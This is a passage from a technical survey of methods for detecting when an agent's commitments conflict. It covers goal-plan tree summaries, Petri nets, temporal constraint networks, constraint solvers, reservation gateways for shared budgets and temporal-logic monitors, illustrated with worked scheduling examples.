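The summaries of effects don't include the Thursday deadline, so the method used alone would postpone emptying the workspace until the report was finished and miss the deadline without reporting a conflict. A detector would need to compare the length of each delay with the time available.

### Resources, Petri nets and constraints

Summaries can also cover quantities. Shaw, Farwer and Bordini (2008), in *Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem*, compute the least and the most of each resource that a goal could use, depending on the choice of plans. Suppose one goal needs $200 to $600 and another needs $300 to $500. An agent with $400 can't achieve both. With $1,100 it can achieve both whichever plans it picks, and with $800 it can achieve both only if it picks suitable plans. This arithmetic works for resources that the agent uses up, such as money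 or fuel. An agent can use the same van for one goal and then for another, so adding up the goals' needs for vans would produce false conflicts.

Shaw and colleagues proved that deciding whether an agent can achieve all its goals in such trees is NP-complete. A program can check a proposed schedule quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The problem is still probably easier than planning from scratch, because the library limits what the agent can do. Summaries avoid much of the search, but they may grow exponentially with the size of the tree.

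Shaw and colleagues still used summaries for resources, but they translated the trees into Petri nets as an alternative way to handle interference between steps. Petri nets are diagrams in which tokens move from place to place as events occur, and a token can stand for a unit of fuel or for permission to change a value. In a test with 30 goals and five resources, they compared an agent that checked its resources before starting a goal with one that started every goal. They ran each setting 50 times. When resources were scarce or moderate, the checking agent achieved 36% to 96% more goals in about the same time. It finished every goal it started, while the other agent spent resources on goals it could not complete.

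*Reasoning about Goal-Plan Trees in Autonomous Agents* (Shaw, 2010) compared the Petri nets with a constraint program, in which a general-purpose solver searches for a schedule that satisfies every rule. In the interference tests, 20 goals stored values in shared variables, and a goal failed if another goal overwrote its value before the first goal had read it. A separate test limited the agent's resources.

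| Test with 20 goals | Goals achieved without checks | With the Petri net | With the constraint program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritten values, small trees | 1.2 on average | 20 | 20 |
| Limited but fairly plentiful resources | 3 to 9 | 16.5 on average | 18 |

The constraint program did better when resources were limited because it started with the goals that needed the least, whereas the Petri net picked at random among the goals it had enough resources to pursue. Starting with the least demanding goals raises the number achieved, but it would be a poor way to choose between promises because it favours whoever asked for the least.

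The checks were slow. With the largest trees in the interference test, which needed about 63 plans per goal, the constraint program took about 93 minutes and the Petri net took under 20, nearly all of it spent loading the net. In the final test, which combined all the kinds of checking, the constraint program handled 75 goals in just over nine hours, while the Petri net software could not load 50. Computers and solvers have improved a great deal since 2010, but these figures are another reason to check each new commitment as it arrives.

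Shaw also tested helpful interactions, where one plan serves several goals. When the shared plans were near the top of the trees, the Petri net achieved 20 goals with about 472 plans, compared with 790 for an agent that ran every plan separately. A detector that calculates each commitment's needs separately and adds them up can therefore report a shortage that would disappear if the agent merged the work.

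Translating goals into Petri nets makes the results harder to trace back to the goals, and Winikoff instead proposes putting the checks in the agent's programming language. The programmer labels each plan with the conditions and resources it requires, and the agent can recompute a label during the run, for example when it finds a shorter route that needs less fuel. Two tests use these labels. *Interfere* is true of a goal if one of its possible next actions would break a condition that another active goal requires. *Culprit* is true of a goal if removing it would ease a resource shortage. The agent pauses a goal while either test is true of it, then resumes it. For example, a Mars rover that has driven to a site won't leave for another goal until it has collected its sample.

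*Culprit* could help someone decide which commitment to renegotiate, although several goals may qualify at once. *Interfere* covers only the next action, so it may become true too late for the agent to choose another plan. Winikoff illustrates the framework with scenarios and gives no experimental results.

### Interleaving single steps

Treating each plan as a block can make compatible goals look incompatible. Yao and Logan's *Action-Level Intention Selection for BDI Agents* gives the example of a Mars rover with two goals. The rover is in position to collect a rock and has an image in its data buffer.

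| Goal | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Rock experiment | Collect a sample, which requires the rover to be in position | Analyse the sample, which overwrites the image |
| Image upload | Compress the image, which must still be in the buffer | Transmit it, which moves the rover out of position |

Whichever plan the rover completes first, the other fails. If earlier steps had produced both the position and the image, a rule that postpones any plan threatening a protected condition would block both plans forever. But if the rover first collects the sample and compresses the image, it can do the two remaining steps in either order.

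Yao and Logan find such orders by simulation. Before each step, their program tries many random ways of continuing and picks the step that led to the most achieved goals. If steps tie, it picks the one that led to the goals taking more similar times to finish. The main tests used 50 sets of ten randomly generated goals whose steps changed a shared pool of 20 true-or-false facts. Each goal could be achieved on its own. The table shows the average number of goals achieved when only these steps changed the facts.

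| Chance that a goal has only one plan | Finish one goal at a time | One step of each goal in turn | Summary information | Simulation of single steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 2.82 | 9.72 | 10 |
| 25% | 8.92 | 2.76 | 9.24 | 10 |
| 50% | 7.92 | 2.44 | 8.88 | 10 |
| 75% | 7.36 | 2.12 | 8.52 | 10 |

Alternating between goals without checks was by far the worst strategy, although these artificial goals interfered with each other much more than ordinary office tasks probably would. Using summary information prevented most failures, but it worked less well when the agent had fewer alternative plans.

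The simulation achieved all ten goals in every set, so the goals were always compatible. Every failure in the other columns came from a bad order or a bad choice of plan. A program that took a failed run as evidence of incompatible commitments would have been wrong each time. Because no set contained incompatible goals, the experiment measures how well these methods avoid interference but not how well they recognize goals that truly conflict. Random simulation is poorly suited to recognizing such goals, because failing to find a working order in a sample does not prove that none exists.

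When outside events changed about two of the 20 facts between steps, the simulation still achieved 9.08 goals on average, compared with 3.28 for finishing one goal at a time. The next-best method, which gives priority to the goal most at risk from outside changes, achieved 8.56. Yao and Logan did not test summary information under these conditions. They describe the extra computation as modest, and the program needs to search again only when the environment changes or a new goal arrives. The developer has to specify the preconditions and effects of every action.

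### Revising a conflicting set of intentions

If no order works, the agent has to change or drop something. *Revising Conflicting Intention Sets in BDI Agents* (Shapiro, Sardina and colleagues, 2012) defines which revisions are acceptable. In its example, a purchasing agent has $1,700 and intends to buy a laptop and a printer. It has chosen a Sony laptop, which may cost up to $1,700, and the printer will cost $300 to $500.

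Suppose first that the agent can only drop intentions. It compares subsets of its intentions by the environments in which they succeed, where an environment fixes outside events such as price changes. One set dominates another if it succeeds in every environment in which the other does:

Γ dominates Γ′ if, for every environment E, success(Γ′, E) implies success(Γ, E).

The agent rules out any set of goals that cannot succeed. It also rules out a set if another non-empty set succeeds in all the same environments and at least one more. It then picks the largest remaining set. Buying only the laptop or only the printer succeeds at any of the expected prices, but buying both fails if they cost more than $1,700 together. The agent therefore drops one purchase, and the rule allows it to drop either.

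Shapiro and colleagues prefer a revision that keeps both goals and changes as little as possible about how the agent pursues them. For example, a Lenovo laptop costs at most $1,000, so the agent can buy both the laptop and the printer for at most $1,500.

The rule for dropping intentions is very cautious. Removing an intention usually makes the rest easier to carry out, so the agent will drop one if the full set fails in any environment, however unlikely. A rental shop that followed this rule would cancel a booking because a returning tent might be damaged. Shapiro and colleagues note that reversing the priorities makes the agent keep more intentions and accept more risk. Neither version includes probabilities or who is owed what. For promises, a sensible addition would be for the agent to drop its own subgoals first and ask the creditor before dropping anything else. The definitions also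 assume that the agent already knows whether a set of intentions would succeed in a given environment, which the summaries, solvers and simulations are meant to determine.

### Agents that write plans in free text

All these methods need a list of the plans available for each goal, and most need a description of what each step changes. A language-model agent usually has neither. It writes a plan in prose, revises it during the work and can improvise steps that nobody listed. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that written plans tend to be far shorter than the logs of the work. A tree built from the plan would therefore leave out much of what the agent does.

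An open-ended set of plans also makes the distinction between definite and potential effects less useful. An effect is definite only if every plan for the goal has it. If the agent can always invent another plan, hardly anything is definite except the goal itself and whatever follows from it. An agent with command-line access can change almost any file, so almost any effect is potential. The check would then return "possible conflict" for nearly every pair of goals.

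The methods are more useful for checking one plan at a time against the protected conditions in the commitment ledger. A clash shows only that this plan conflicts with an earlier promise, so the agent can look for a different plan, such as one that copies the figures before emptying the workspace. If the agent repeatedly fails to find a compatible plan, it would be justified in warning a person. A language model could list the likely effects of each step, though it would miss some.

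A language-model agent's promises and tasks usually state the result that someone wants, even when nobody has written down how to produce it. This is an advantage over the platforms that Winikoff and colleagues criticized, which had detailed procedures but often no statement of what a goal was for. Knowing the desired result is sometimes enough to find a conflict. For example, if three customers each need a tent on the same day, the agent needs three tents, whatever plan it writes.

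## Checking time, capacity and logical consistency

A program can check many promises using only their dates and quantities, without a description of the steps needed to fulfil them. Suppose an agent that maintains a website has promised Ana that it will finish deploying a new version by 12:00. Ben, who is showing the old version to a client, asks the agent not to start before 11:30, and it agrees. The deployment takes at least 60 minutes, but the two promises leave only 30, so the agent can't keep both. A program that compared only the two times would miss this conflict, because 11:30 is earlier than 12:00.

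### Deadlines and negative cycles

Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991), in *Temporal constraint networks*, describe a method that finds every conflict of this kind. Each event is a variable whose value is a time, and each constraint limits the gap between two events:

a ≤ Y − X ≤ b.

A set of such constraints is a simple temporal network. One event stands for time zero, so clock times can be written as constraints of the same form. In the deployment case, let Z be 9:00, S the start and E the end, with times in minutes. The program rewrites each constraint as an upper bound, Y − X ≤ w, and represents it as an arrow of length w from X to Y.

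| Promise or fact | Upper bound | Arrow | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: finished by 12:00 | E − Z ≤ 180 | Z → E | 180 |
| The deployment takes at least 60 minutes | S − E ≤ −60 | E → S | −60 |
| Ben: no start before 11:30 | Z − S ≤ −150 | S → Z | −150 |

The arrows form a loop from Z to E to S and back to Z. If we add the three inequalities, the variables on the left cancel and leave 0. The right-hand sides add to 180 − 60 − 150 = −30. The constraints therefore imply 0 ≤ −30, which is false whatever times the agent picks. A loop with a negative total is called a negative cycle, and finding one proves that no schedule satisfies all the constraints.

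Conversely, if there is no negative cycle, the program can schedule each event at a time equal to the length of the shortest path to it from time zero. The shortest path to Y is never longer than the shortest path to X plus the arrow from X to Y, so these times satisfy every upper bound. A simple temporal network therefore has a schedule exactly when it has no negative cycle.

The cycle also shows what to renegotiate. Its total of −30 means that its constraints must loosen by a total of 30 minutes. Ana could accept 12:30, Ben could accept 11:00, or each could move by 15 minutes. Removing any one arrow breaks the cycle, so a negative cycle that passes through each event only once gives a minimal conflict set. Other negative cycles may remain in the network, so the program has to run again after each repair.

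Shortest paths are also useful before a conflict arises. With only Ana's promise in the network, the shortest path from Z to S is 180 − 60 = 120, so the deployment has to start by 11:00. An agent that computed this before replying to Ben could have offered to wait until 11:00. Dechter and colleagues prove that every time in such a window is part of some complete schedule, so the agent can safely offer any of them. Once someone accepts a time, the other windows may shrink.

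The Floyd–Warshall algorithm, the standard way to compute the paths, takes a number of steps proportional to the cube of the number of events. Forty commitments, each with a start and an end, give 81 events when time zero is included, which means about 530,000 small steps. A computer does this in a fraction of a second, so an agent can run the check before every promise.

If the deployment may take anywhere from 20 to 60 minutes, the constraint 20 ≤ E − S ≤ 60 lets the program choose any duration in that range. It will choose 30 minutes or less and report that both promises fit, but the agent can't control how long the deployment takes. To check whether the agent can be sure of meeting Ana's deadline, the program should use the longest likely duration.

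### When either job can go first

A simple temporal network can't represent alternatives. Dechter and colleagues give an example about two commuters:

- John left home between 7:10 and 7:20. He drives to work in 30 to 40 minutes or takes a bus, which needs at least 60.
- Fred arrived at work between 8:00 and 8:10. He drives in 20 to 30 minutes or takes a carpool, which needs 40 to 50.
- John arrived 10 to 20 minutes after Fred left home.

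Each combination of choices gives a separate simple network, and three of the four have a schedule. The fourth, in which John takes the bus and Fred takes the carpool, has none. John's bus arrives at 8:10 at the earliest. Fred's carpool has to leave by 7:30 to reach work by 8:10, which requires John to arrive by 7:50.

Agents face the same kind of choice whenever two jobs need the same machine and either can go first. Each such pair doubles the number of combinations, so 30 pairs give about a billion. Deciding whether any combination satisfies every constraint is NP-hard, even if no constraint has more than two alternatives. In practice, search programs avoid much of the work by discarding a partial combination as soon as it contains a negative cycle.

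Dechter and colleagues also describe a faster test, which repeatedly tightens the constraints by looking at three events at a time. In small early experiments with five to seven events, it always found the exact windows. But it can miss conflicts. Suppose four jobs each need one of three time slots, and no two can share a slot. Any three of the jobs fit, so the test doesn't detect that the four can't all fit, just as checking smaller groups missed the conflict in the example of two tents and three customers.

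### Counting units and the time between uses

A reusable resource, such as a server or a van, becomes available again after each use. A set of commitments with fixed times fits a resource of R units if, at every time t,

the sum of rᵢ over all commitments i in use at t ≤ R,

where rᵢ is the number of units that commitment i needs. The demand changes only when some use starts or ends, so the program needs to check only those moments.

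In *Commitment Management Through Constraint Reification*, Chalmers, Preece and colleagues extend this check to show which commitments an agent would have to break to accept a new one. In their example, two suppliers pool 12 and 10 units of a resource. They have already promised 5 units for periods 1 to 5 (c1), 3 units for periods 7 to 10 (c2) and 5 units for periods 1 to 7 (c3). A customer now asks for 15 units throughout periods 1 to 10.

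| Periods | Existing commitments in use | Units already promised | Units with the new request | Units available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | c1, c3 | 10 | 25 | 22 |
| 6 | c3 | 5 | 20 | 22 |
| 7 | c2, c3 | 8 | 23 | 22 |
| 8–10 | c2 | 3 | 18 | 22 |

The request conflicts with c1 and c3 together in the first five periods, and with c2 and c3 together in period 7. To find ways to resolve these conflicts, the program uses constraint reification: it gives each commitment a variable that is 1 if the suppliers keep it and 0 if they break it, and multiplies the commitment's units by that variable in the sum. If the suppliers must not break a commitment, a user can fix its variable at 1 so that the solver looks only for solutions that keep it.

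Chalmers and colleagues list four main choices: reject the request, break c1 and c2, break c3, or break c1 and c3. The last breaks c1 unnecessarily, since breaking c3 alone frees enough units. A program that advises someone on which promise to withdraw should leave out such choices.

Their program can favour the new request, the existing commitments or one particular supplier. For an agent that makes promises to people, favouring existing commitments is the natural default, because nobody is relying on the new request yet.

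Cleaning and setup also use up capacity. If every use needs the same cleanup time afterwards, the program can add that time to each booking. Suppose a company has two test servers that each need an hour's reset after a job. The agent has promised three two-hour jobs, starting at 9:00 (A), 10:00 (B) and 11:00 (C).

| Time | Jobs running | Job whose server is resetting | Servers needed | Servers available |
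|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00–10:00 | A | None | 1 | 2 |
| 10:00–11:00 | A, B | None | 2 | 2 |
| 11:00–12:00 | B, C | A | 3 | 2 |
| 12:00–13:00 | C | B | 2 | 2 |
| 13:00–14:00 | None | C | 1 | 2 |

Two servers would be enough all day without the resets, but the resets leave the agent one server short from 11:00 to 12:00. Starting C at noon solves the problem. If a technician has to do each reset and can handle only one at a time, the program also has to schedule the resets as jobs.

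Extending each booking by a fixed amount doesn't work if the setup time depends on what came before. A van needs ten minutes between two deliveries in the same street and an hour between two towns. The program then needs an either/or constraint for each pair of deliveries:

start of B ≥ end of A + travel time from A to B, or
start of A ≥ end of B + travel time from B to A.

Forty deliveries by one van make 780 such pairs, so the program needs a search in place of a simple count.

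### Feasibility as a constraint problem

Real commitments often combine deadlines, shared resources and limits on who can do what. Günay and Yolum treat checking whether an agent can keep a set of commitments as a constraint satisfaction problem. Such a problem has variables, possible values for each, and constraints on which values can go together. A solver searches for values that satisfy every constraint. Any it finds form a plan for keeping all the commitments. If the solver rules out every combination, the commitments are infeasible as described.

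Suppose an agent schedules visits for a repair firm. The firm has two technicians, Maya and Tom, who work from 1 p.m. to 5 p.m. The agent has promised three visits of two hours each. Ana's boiler and Ben's cooker run on gas, and only Maya is qualified for gas work. Ana is home from 2 p.m., and Ben has to leave at 4 p.m. Cleo needs a window fixed and can take a visit at any time. Each visit has two variables, the start time and the technician.

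If we ignore driving time, Maya can visit Ben from 1 p.m. to 3 p.m. and Ana from 3 p.m. to 5 p.m., while Tom fixes Cleo's window. If the drive from Ben to Ana takes half an hour, Maya can't finish at Ana's until 5:30 p.m. Visiting Ana first doesn't help, because Ben would have to leave before Maya finished his visit. No schedule works, even though the technicians have eight hours between them for six hours of visits and half an hour of driving. Cancelling Cleo's visit would not help, because it has nothing to do with the conflict.

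A program can detect some conflicts without searching through possible schedules. For example, if three two-hour jobs must run one at a time on the same server between 9:00 and 14:00, they need six hours, but only five are available. It makes sense to run simple checks like this first, because they are quick and any conflict they find is certain. A set of commitments that passes them may still be impossible to fulfill, as the repair visits show.

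The model also has to cover what other people might do. Günay and Yolum's feasibility test can include conditional commitments, so if an agent quotes ten customers a price for its one van on the same day, its commitments are infeasible together, even though it may expect only one customer to accept. Running the solver twice helps, first with only the active commitments and then with the open offers included. If only the second run fails, the agent still has time to withdraw offers or limit them to the first customer who accepts.

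Günay and Yolum note that feasibility also depends on what an agent expects from others. For example, the repair firm may have promised a new boiler for Friday because its supplier promised delivery on Thursday. The program can represent the delivery as a boiler that becomes available on Thursday. Removing the delivery and rerunning the solver shows which of the firm's promises depend on the supplier.

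If the agent cannot meet all its commitments, Günay and Yolum mention two ways to choose which to break. The agent can favour the creditor whose opinion matters more to it, or it can break the one commitment that needs the most resources instead of several smaller ones. Making up for a broken commitment creates a new one, such as a replacement lecture, which can conflict with the rest of the timetable, so the program should check the remedy before the agent offers it.

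### Adding formulas one at a time

*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) uses a solver to test whether a language model's answers to several questions about one situation can all be true. A "commitment" here is a claim that follows from an answer. The experiment involved no agent, actions or promises, but the procedure would work in much the same way for promises once they are translated into formulas.

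Each case file contains facts and rules, for example about meetings and rooms. The model receives about five related questions and labels the statement in each as entailed by the file, contradicted by it, or unknown. The method then has four steps:

1. The language model translates its answer into a formula. "Entailed" adds the statement, "contradicted" adds its negation, and "unknown" adds nothing.
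2. A program adds the formula to the case file and the formulas from earlier answers. A solver tests whether the whole set is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of values makes everything in it true.
3. If the set is unsatisfiable, the solver returns an unsat core. This is a group of the answers' formulas that already contradict each other, given the case file.
4. The language model sees the core and proposes a repair. It can change the newest answer, weaken the formula for it, or retract earlier answers. The solver tests each proposal. Among those that work, the program picks the one that retracts the fewest earlier answers. If there is a tie, it prefers to keep the newest answer's label, and then to use the simplest formula.

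In symbols, if P is the case file and ψᵢ the formula from answer i, the set after t answers is

Bₜ = P ∧ ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ ψₜ.

A contradiction appears at answer t if Bₜ₋₁ is satisfiable and Bₜ is not.

The deployment case shows how this would apply to promises. The case file contains the fact E − S ≥ 60. Ana's promise adds E ≤ 180, and the set is still satisfiable. Ben's promise adds S ≥ 150, which makes the set unsatisfiable. The core contains both promises. Changing Ben's time from 11:30 to 11:00 would be the preferred repair because it makes the set satisfiable again without retracting any earlier promise.

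An unsat core can be larger than a minimal conflict set, since solvers may include formulas that play no part in the contradiction. A program can shrink the core by testing the formulas one at a time, as it would a planner's goals. This is worth doing before anyone contacts a customer, because an extra formula might represent a promise that the agent has no reason to change.

The benchmark has 390 case files with 2,450 sets of questions. The files cover logical relations (120), timing (100), policies (80) and missing information (90). Salla and colleagues measured the share of sets whose answers were all consistent, the share of answers that were correct, and the number of answers that would have to change to make a set consistent. They also recorded how early contradictions appeared and how often a consistent set became inconsistent. The table gives the main results for the model DeepSeek-R1,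 with running time relative to the first row.

| Method | Consistent sets | Correct answers | Changes needed per set | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer each question separately | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.9 | 1.00 |
| Reason step by step | 0.60 | 0.84 | 1.7 | 1.16 |
| Take the majority of 20 attempts at each question | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.6 | 2.75 |
| Solver check | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.6 | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.3 | 1.55 |

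Without the solver, improving the answers to individual questions did little for consistency. The majority vote gave the most correct answers but left more than a third of the sets contradictory. Checking and repair raised the share of consistent sets from 0.56 to 0.94. For the four other models in the full comparison, the share rose from 0.46–0.55 to 0.88–0.92.

The rise is partly a result of the test's design, because the method rejects answers that the solver finds inconsistent and the measure then uses satisfiability to score the rest. A model could also score perfectly by answering "unknown" every time, since this adds no formulas. Salla and colleagues found that the share of "unknown" answers hardly changed and accuracy rose slightly, so the models did not simply stop answering.

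The check itself produced most of the benefit, raising the average share of consistent sets across the five models from 0.52 to 0.84. Letting the model try again raised it to 0.88, and showing it the unsat core raised it to 0.91. The core would probably matter more for an agent's promises, because someone has to decide which customer to contact.

Repair is also the hardest step to adapt to agents. A model can simply retract an answer, but an agent remains bound by a promise until someone with the authority to release it does so. Counting retractions also gives a casual offer the same weight as a paid booking. A version for agents should leave accepted promises alone by default and revise the new promise before the agent sends it. If that fails, it could propose which creditors (the parties owed the promises) to ask for a release, weighing what each would lose.

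### What a solver's verdict guarantees

If a correct solver finds a set of formulas unsatisfiable, no assignment of values satisfies them all. If it finds the set satisfiable, it can supply values that do, and a simple program can check them. Whether these results also hold for the agent's promises depends on how the promises were translated into formulas, and different translation mistakes affect the two verdicts differently.

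| Mistake in the formulas | Can a reported conflict be false? | Can the solver miss a conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| A promise or rule is missing, or a formula is too loose | No | Yes |
| A way of keeping a promise is missing, or a formula is too strict | Yes | No |
| A formula has the wrong date or object | Yes | Yes |

The first row holds because adding a constraint can only rule out schedules. If the recorded promises conflict, they will still conflict when a missing one is added, so a reported conflict is valid even if the list is incomplete. Finding no conflict is less reliable, because if the agent forgot to record a promise to Dana, the solver may find a schedule that omits it.

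In the repair example, the second row would apply if the firm could borrow a qualified technician for the afternoon. A person who sees "only Maya can do gas work" in the conflict report can easily correct it.

Translation errors are common enough to matter. Salla and colleagues hand-checked a sample of extracted formulas and found about 93% of them correct, though the paper gives two different sample sizes. At that rate, if errors were independent, ten formulas, one for each of ten commitments, would all be correct about 48% of the time. Some formulas contained irrelevant variables, others omitted a consequence they should have included, and one was ambiguous about what it affirmed or denied.

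Salla and colleagues' method changes an answer to "unknown" if the translation fails or the solver runs for more than 30 seconds. They call this conservative, which is reasonable for answers, because "unknown" is a weaker claim than a definite answer. Treating promises this way would be risky, because a promise that the program can't translate must still be kept, and leaving it out makes the remaining promises look easier to keep. The detector should pass such a promise to a person or at least report that its check is incomplete.

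*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) turns written procedures into tests for agents, and translates each procedure twice to catch mistakes. A language model writes a set of rules for the agent's tool calls and, separately, a model of what each tool requires and changes. A solver then looks for sequences of calls that satisfy the rules but break a requirement in the tool model, and for sequences that the tool model allows and only one rule forbids. Either result points to an error in one of the two versions, such as a missing precondition.

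The same comparison could work for a single promise. Suppose one translation of Ben's "not before 11:30" limits the start of the deployment and another limits its end. The solver can search for a schedule that fits one reading but violates the other, such as a deployment from 11:00 to 12:00. The agent could then ask Ben whether that schedule would be all right, a question much easier to answer than one about a formula.

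Anand and colleagues generated 703 test cases, of which 297 passed the automatic comparison. They reviewed these and removed 12, mostly because of technical problems such as a rule that required an exact string. They found no case in which both versions contained the same invented requirement. Still, two translations by similar models can contain the same misreading, so their agreement doesn't prove that either matches the original text. The solver also checked only sequences of up to 16 calls, so it could have missed errors that appear in longer ones.

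### Running the check before the agent accepts

A check is most useful just before the agent sends a message or calls a tool that would create a commitment, because the agent can still refuse or suggest another time. Code in the harness should run the check automatically, because the model can't be relied on to do it. In OutfitterBench, for example, the shop agent looked up a lantern booking and then accepted an overlapping one.

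The program also has to run again when circumstances change. As events happen, it can replace their variables with the actual times. Suppose Ben never asked for a delay and the deployment started at 10:50. At 11:20, it becomes clear that the work will take 90 minutes in total. The expected end moves to 12:20, so the program can warn Ana 40 minutes before her deadline.

Checking before accepting is not enough if several sessions work at once. Suppose a company has AED 70,000 (UAE dirhams) left in its travel budget, and two sessions are about to accept hotel offers, one for AED 52,000 and the other for AED 40,000. Both sessions read the balance before either accepts, so each finds enough money and goes ahead. Both checks were correct when they ran, but the company now owes AED 92,000.

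*From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) proposes preventing this by reserving the money before the agent accepts. Agents exchange offers, and each counter-offer needs separate approval, but only another program, the gateway, can issue an acceptance. The gateway checks the budget and records the reservation in one transaction, a group of operations that the database carries out as a single unit. Transactions that affect the same budget take effect one after the other. In the example, the first session's transaction lowers the available balance to AED 18,000, so the gateway rejects the second.

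If B is the budget, C the amount already committed, R the set of open reservations and E(o) the most that offer o could cost, the gateway accepts the offer only if

C + the sum of E(r) for all r in R + E(o) ≤ B.

The gateway uses the maximum cost because an offer may include cancellation charges. If it can't work out a maximum, it doesn't accept the offer automatically. A revised offer counts as a new one, so a check on the earlier terms doesn't apply to it.

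Eberhardt and Habiba illustrate the rule with an airline that needs 300 rooms after a disrupted flight and has AED 200,000 to spend. No single hotel has enough rooms, so the airline makes three separate deals.

| Hotel | Rooms | Price per room (AED) | Amount reserved (AED) | Left in the budget (AED) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 600 | 72,000 | 128,000 |
| B | 100 | 580 | 58,000 | 70,000 |
| C | 80 | 650 | 52,000 | 18,000 |

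The hotels need similar protection for their rooms. When a hotel's gateway receives an acceptance, it checks whether the rooms already allocated plus the new ones exceed the total. If they don't, it allocates the new rooms and records the confirmation in one transaction. Otherwise it closes the offer and can't confirm it later.

In this design, the hotel's offer does not hold rooms, so two airlines can receive offers for the same rooms, and the hotel may refuse the one whose acceptance arrives later. The hotel could instead reserve rooms when it makes an offer, but then it would turn away other guests while the airline decides. An agent that makes offers without reserving anything should say that the offers depend on availability. Otherwise the customer may reasonably take an offer as a promise.

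The hardest case is when the airline accepts an offer, reserves the money and hears nothing by the deadline. The hotel may have confirmed, but its message may be delayed. If the airline releases the money and spends it on another hotel, it may owe both. Eberhardt and Habiba's gateway therefore keeps the money reserved until it has verified that the hotel confirmed or closed the offer. However, this means a hotel whose system is down can tie up the airline's money indefinitely. Each acceptance also has a unique identifier, so resending it doesn't reserve the money twice.

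Eberhardt and Habiba prove that these rules keep the total within the budget. An acceptance adds to the total only after the check, a confirmation moves the amount from reserved to committed without changing the total, and a closure lowers it. They also used a program to explore every reachable state of a small model with two deals, between 448 and 576 states depending on the settings, and found no violations. When they removed the budget or room check, the model overcommitted, and when they released money at the deadline, a confirmed booking could lose its funding. They have not built the gateway, so these results support the rules but do not show how well a working system would follow them.

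The proof assumes that everyone who can spend the money or allocate the rooms uses the same ledger. A receptionist who writes a booking in a paper diary, or an agent that promises a room in an email without reserving it, can still cause a double booking. To catch the agent's promise, the harness would have to search outgoing messages for promises and hold back any message whose promise lacks a matching reservation, which reintroduces the errors that come with detecting promises in text.

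Budgets and room counts are simple enough to check inside a transaction. But a solver that schedules forty repair visits may need several seconds, and blocking all other sessions for that long could be impractical. A common solution is to give the ledger a version number that goes up with every change. The program records the number, runs the solver and saves the new promise only if the number is still the same. If another session has added a promise, the program runs the solver again with that promise included.

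An agent should reserve all the resources a commitment needs in one transaction. Otherwise one session may reserve the last van while another reserves the last qualified driver, and neither can make its delivery.

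## Monitoring trajectories with rules and language-model judges

A monitor follows an agent's trajectory and checks it against stated rules, either while the agent works or afterwards, whereas a solver tests a list of commitments at one moment. Some monitors use rules written in a formal language, while others have a language model read the log and look for mistakes.

### Rules, events and verdicts

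A rule-based monitor first turns the log into events, such as "the agent cancels booking 12". Suppose a shop forbids its agent to cancel a confirmed booking without the customer's consent. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, the rule is

□ ∀b (cancel(b) → ◆ consent(b)).

The square means "at every point in the run" and the filled diamond means "now or earlier". So for every booking b, whenever the agent cancels b, the customer must already have agreed to it. A rule can also look ahead. With an open diamond for "now or later", the rule that a refund must follow every cancellation is

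□ ∀b (cancel(b) → ◇ refund(b)).

After each event, the monitor assigns a verdict to each rule. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) uses four verdicts, because a rule that is unmet now may still be satisfied later. A rule is permanently violated if no continuation of the run can satisfy it, and permanently satisfied if no continuation can violate it. Otherwise it is satisfied or violated "so far".

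| Event | No cancellation without consent | Refund after each cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent confirms Cleo's booking | Satisfied so far | Satisfied so far |
| Cleo agrees to cancel | Satisfied so far | Satisfied so far |
| The agent cancels Cleo's booking | Satisfied so far | Violated so far |
| The agent refunds Cleo | Satisfied so far | Satisfied so far |
| The agent cancels Ben's booking without asking | Permanently violated | Violated so far |

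The refund rule has no deadline, so the monitor can't mark it as permanently violated while the run continues. Adding "within 14 days" fixes this if the log records dates.

To avoid rereading the log, the monitor translates each rule into a finite automaton, a small set of states with a transition for each kind of event. It stores only which state each booking is in, so the work per event does not grow with the length of the run.

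### Unbroken promises that the agent can't keep together

Suppose an agent promises a customer, Dana, that it will correct invoice 17. Before doing so, it promises an auditor that it will leave invoice 17 unchanged from now on. A monitor that checks each promise separately finds nothing wrong:

| Event | Promise to Dana | Promise to the auditor | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent promises Dana a correction | Not yet kept | Not yet made | Possible |
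| The agent promises the auditor no changes | Not yet kept | Unbroken | Impossible |
| The run ends without a correction | Broken | Kept | Impossible |

After the second event, the agent could still keep either promise but not both, so neither separate verdict is permanent. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints* therefore adds a "global" monitor for all the rules joined by "and", alongside the monitors for single rules. The global monitor reports a permanent violation as soon as the agent makes the second promise. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) had already described this kind of early detection for business processes, such as purchase orders.

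Releases complicate the method because the auditor might later allow the correction, and a careful rule would include that exception. Both promises can then be kept if the auditor gives permission, so the global monitor reports no permanent violation. But the two promises still conflict under the definition of incompatibility used here, because the agent can't give itself permission. A monitor for commitments should therefore test only continuations in which nobody grants a new release, and update its verdict if somebody does.

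The monitor also needs information about what is physically possible. If a shop has only two tents, it can't keep three promises of a tent for the same weekend, but the monitor can't detect this conflict without a rule that states the limit. *Monitoring Hybrid Process Specifications with Conflict Management* (2021) combines rules with models of the steps a process can take, which supply some of this information. It also continues to distinguish between possible next steps after a conflict becomes certain, because they break different rules. In the invoice case, correcting the invoice would break the promise to the auditor, and leaving it alone would break the promise to Dana. Someone has to choose between these, but the monitor can show which promise each option would break.

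Joining the rules can produce a very large automaton, which in the worst case needs a state for every combination of states in the separate ones. Forty promises with three states each have about 12 quintillion combinations. A monitor can avoid most of them by joining only promises that concern the same object, but it will then miss conflicts over something the promises share indirectly, such as an employee's time. For fixed dates and quantities, a satisfiability check is usually simpler. Combined monitors are more useful when the conflict depends on the order of events, as with the invoice.

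### What agent logs leave out

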